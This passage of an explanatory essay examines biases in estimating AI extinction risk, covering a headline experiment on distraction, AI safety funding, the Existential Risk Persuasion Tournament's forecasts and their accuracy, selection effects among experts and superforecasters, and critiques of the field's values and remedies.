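| Capability of AI to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.31 |
| Capability of AI to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
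| The same, 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

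Only one result supports the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the likely impact of present harms 0.42 lower. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will seem to succeed by luck. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The larger experiment in June found a small rise, with a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, which makes a true drop of 0.42 among Americans unlikely. However, half of the participants in May were British, and the third experiment did not include Britain.

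The control group is a weakness in the design. People who read about extinction were also reading about AI, and that alone may have made all of AI's dangers seem greater. This could have hidden a small distraction effect. A control group that read neutral news about AI would have been a better comparison.

The experiments also did not require participants to choose between dangers. They could rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas an editor has one front page and a parliament has a limited number of sitting days. Five headlines cannot reproduce the effect of months of coverage, and the experiments cannot show how a company divides its staff between problems. The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, reports Hoes's cautious conclusion that discussing distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. That is a fair summary of the results, but it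 leaves open whether politicians and editors are distracted.

In a 2020 survey, Ann Bostrom and colleagues tested the idea that people have a limited "worry budget", so that concern about one threat crowds out concern about another. About 800 participants could select any of six policies, three against pandemics and three against climate change. Those who had just answered questions about the coronavirus gave more support to the pandemic policies, and those who had just answered questions about climate change gave more to the climate policies. But people who supported action on one threat were also more likely to support action on the other.

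A single law can address more than one kind of harm. The European Union's AI Act bans some existing practices, such as social scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks. This one example does not prove that lawmakers never neglect one danger for another. To test Lennard's charge properly, researchers would have to compare what newspapers printed and legislators debated before and after the warnings of September 2026.

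### Money for AI safety

Dangers compete more for money than for concern, because a dollar spent on one cannot be spent on another. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that people spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. That year Toby Ord pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant. NASA was by then spending around $150 million a year on defence against asteroids. Public and private climate finance came to more than $600 billion a year, though most of it paid for projects that also earn an income, such as wind farms.

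Governments have since put more money into AI safety. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the team that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. A current worldwide total would depend on what counts as safety work, because some of what companies do, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably, makes a product both safer and easier to sell.

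If human extinction is valued at Posner's $600 trillion, the $50 million spent in 2020 implies a chance of 1 in 12 million a year that AI kills everyone. Someone who puts that chance at 1% over the rest of the century, or about 1 in 7,500 a year, would think the implied figure 1,600 times too low. If spending has grown tenfold since then, they would still think the implied figure 160 times too low. By the editors' rule, governments would need to know what another $50 million would achieve before concluding that they should spend 160 times as much. That is much harder to work out for AI than for asteroids, because astronomers can count the asteroids they have found.

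## Do experts and trained forecasters escape these biases?

A government needs an estimate of the danger from AI to judge whether another $50 million for AI safety is worth spending, and it will probably ask specialists. If apocalyptic thinking inflates estimates of risk, it may especially affect people who spend their careers on human extinction. Cautious generalists who expect next year to look like this one may be more prone to the opposite error, if people do tend to neglect extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought both groups together and paid them to debate the risks.

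### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics over a year or two. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or general existential risk. In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on how active and accurate participants were.

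Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the next stage, in which the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. The teams wrote down their main arguments on both sides, and good explanations could win prizes.

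Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also guess what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more if they guess well. Past experiments support the method, according to Scott Alexander's analysis *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten), but they can't show that it works for events decades away.

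The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median estimates for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the discussion below it, and a later post by the institute and Rose Hadshar.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
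|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. In proportion, however, they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war, even though nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for diseases and nuclear weapons. Part of the gap may therefore come from a general view of how fragile humanity is, or from a habit of giving large or small numbers.

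Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when the outcome would come too late to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for distant dates and overestimated how worried the others were.

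The overestimate is clearly an error, because the others' forecasts are on record. The contrast between forecasts for near and distant dates is weaker evidence, because someone who fears only machines far more capable than those of 2022 had no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024.

The debate was also rather poor. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant remembered a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames, who often took more than a week to reply. Even open-minded people might have failed to persuade one another under these conditions.

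The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed eightfold, but both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers.

### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

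| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster general progress in AI probably explains all four, so together they provide little more evidence than a single test.

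The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

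Neither the experts nor the trained forecasters did especially well. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well.

Superforecasters have since revised their views of AI more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the public to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from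 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

The same survey covered artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. On the speed of progress, superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. Their median date for such a system, if it does come, is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

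Even these forecasts may be too slow. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

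### Why three years say little about 2100

The participants who were most accurate up to 2025 don't agree about the risk of extinction. The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

The disagreement about extinction is also only partly about how fast AI will advance. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the table because not everyone answered.) Even on that assumption, the experts' median was six times as high. The two groups still disagreed about whether people could control such a machine and whether it could or would kill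 nearly everyone, and test scores in mathematics have little bearing on those questions.

Human survival would also provide almost no evidence about which group judged the risk better. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 97%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962 ÷ 0.97). Survival to 2030, when the next large set of questions resolves, would be even weaker evidence, because the median probabilities of extinction by AI by then are 0.0001% for the superforecasters and 0.02% for the experts.

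Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. A surprising result would test the assumptions about AI behind each group's risk estimates, but not the estimates themselves.

### Who joins each group

People who think extinction unlikely rarely make a career of studying it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scientists think extinction this century is fairly likely. If half of those 100 take up the subject, along with one in a hundred of the other 900, the field has 59 members, and 50 of them (85%) think extinction fairly likely, compared with 10% of the original scientists. A politician who polled the field would get a very misleading idea of what scientists think, even though nobody in this example has reasoned badly.

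The tournament's experts show signs of such selection. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

A field can also attract alarmed people because the danger is real, just as most people who study cancer think it is deadly. A better check is to ask specialists who did not choose extinction as their subject. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Concern about AI is therefore common outside the small field of existential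 risk. These researchers know how AI systems work but may know little about how a catastrophe would unfold.

Superforecasters are selected differently. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that they are about 1.5% of a group of people who volunteered for forecasting tournaments, and warns that the clear-cut questions in these tournaments don't resemble messier real-world problems. When a question resolves within a year or two, the answer is often that little has changed. People who expect little to change will do well on such questions, and may become superforecasters partly for that reason.

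The usual way of scoring forecasts also hardly penalises anyone for making a small probability much too small. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Suppose that 2 of 100 unlikely events happen. A forecaster who correctly gives each a 2% chance scores 0.0196, and one who gives each only 0.1% scores 0.0200. The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of twenty but would rank only slightly lower. A good record in such a tournament therefore doesn't show whether someone can reliably distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk, which is what the two groups disagree about.

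Employees of AI companies are an extreme case of a selected group with special knowledge. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public many of the same questions. The sample was 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

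Among both staff and the public, people who thought AI would do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. The researchers think this suggests that the two groups share a theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of AI. The staff use the newest systems every day, and people who expected a lot from AI have mostly been right since 2022. The staff also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will transform the world, and its success makes many of them richer. The survey can't separate what they have learned from what they believed when they applied. It also covered only abilities and jobs, so it doesn't show whether staff overestimate the risk of extinction.

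Specialists are not generally gloomy about AI. In the institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Contested values in risk estimates

A group of like-minded people may share moral assumptions as well as expectations. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk has grown up around a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being) and a strong form of longtermism, in which the far future usually outweighs the present. They think few people hold all three views. They cite one survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs, and another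 of Hughes's World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the members who replied were men.

These values affect the estimates by shaping how the risk is defined. Bostrom has counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, it would count as the same kind of catastrophe as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They also complain that newspapers report Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as though it were a chance of extinction.

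One reply is that scholars should be free to explore unusual ideas, since they don't make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that the field seeks influence and already has some. They point to mentions by a British prime minister and in a report by the UN Secretary-General. This influence is a good reason to involve more kinds of people, but it doesn't show that anyone's probability estimates are wrong.

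Ord's more substantial reply is that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time to decide what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. Their objection is right about stagnation or a stable tyranny, but it is much weaker for extinction. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and they recommend studying its probability separately from the ethics. The tournament did roughly that by defining its disasters by how many people died or survived, so its medians of 1% and 6% don't depend on anyone's idea of utopia.

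Shared values could still influence which dangers researchers think about. Cremer and Kemp say that a field looking for a single hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They think AI gets priority over climate change because people can tell a more complete story about it, while climate change would do its damage by making wars, famines and other disasters worse. Few of the superforecasters had links with effective altruism, yet they too thought AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or an engineered disease. But the organisers chose the questions, and considering dangers one at a time can hide how they combine. If Cremer and Kemp are right about that, the field may be underestimating the total risk.

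Their criticism is strongest on remedies. Ord considers AI the largest risk of the century, yet they point out that his recommendations favour research on safe AI over delaying or stopping its development. Bostrom has discussed constant surveillance of everyone as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Someone could accept all of Ord's and Bostrom's probabilities and still reject both policies, because a probability doesn't determine how much freedom or progress is worth giving up.

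### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training can improve forecasts of ordinary events. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe a huge contest on world politics that tested training against biases, teamwork, the selection of the best forecasters and ways of combining their answers. The persuasion tournament used a training module that had raised accuracy in a randomised trial. But training of this kind relies on questions that soon have answers, and nobody knows whether the skill carries over to extinction. (Teaching the public about expected value, a related skill, left its priorities unchanged.)

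Structured elicitation means collecting judgements by fixed rules, for example by having people write down their reasons, forecast separately and then combine their answers. There is good evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy. In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. Combining works because individual errors partly cancel out, so it can't correct an error everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

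Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness, because rewarding people for agreeing with a group could just strengthen the group's habits. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The superforecasters who were best at guessing other people's answers gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by AI, well below the 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This might mean that better forecasters are less worried, but it could also reflect the group's habits.

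Wording can also distort the results of a careful survey. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how the institute had handled a question about what other panellists would say, and the institute revised its report. Asking for odds instead of percentages greatly lowered the public's estimates of the probability of extinction, but the institute had not tested this on the experts or superforecasters when it published the tournament's results.

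Debates between opponents have so far helped more to identify disagreements than to resolve them. In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics for a more focused discussion. According to Astral Codex Ten, the tournament participants whom the institute called back mostly kept their views. Such debates did show that people who disagree widely about 2100 have similar expectations for the next few years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes new tournaments that would keep scoring short-term accuracy while testing ways to advance long-term debates. Smaller teams that talk face to face would be an obvious change to try.

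Cremer and Kemp's remedy is a more varied field, with assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate its policy proposals. They cite theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a group of individually better but similar ones. They also cite citizens' assemblies on climate change that recommended ambitious policies. But the theory requires people to approach a problem in usefully different ways, and an assembly can recommend ambitious policies without judging the risks accurately. In the tournament, the public sample forecast much worse than either the experts or the trained forecasters. There is a much better case for asking citizens which risks are worth taking, because specialists have no special authority on that question.

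Hughes's remedy, in which people ask themselves whether they are being utopian, apocalyptic, fatalist or messianic, seems to be untested. Researchers could easily test it by randomly assigning half of a group of forecasters to answer his four questions before they forecast AI progress over the next two years, and comparing the two halves' accuracy. If the questions only made everyone more moderate, they would have made the forecasts of 2022 less accurate, because the outcomes for AI were more extreme than most people expected.

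Yudkowsky warned that knowing about biases can make a debate worse if people use that knowledge only to dismiss their opponents. A sceptic can say that the experts are a self-selected group drawn to apocalyptic ideas, and an expert can say that the superforecasters were rewarded for predicting that nothing would happen. Both descriptions are partly true, but neither is evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

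Scott Alexander had a motive to make such an accusation, since he put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% and the tournament's figures were far lower. He considered whether bad incentives or incompetent forecasters could explain the difference and decided they couldn't. He then lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He refused to lower it further partly because the sceptics' arguments seemed weak, which is the kind of reason Yudkowsky recommends. But he had read those arguments in McCluskey's account, and McCluskey was on his side.
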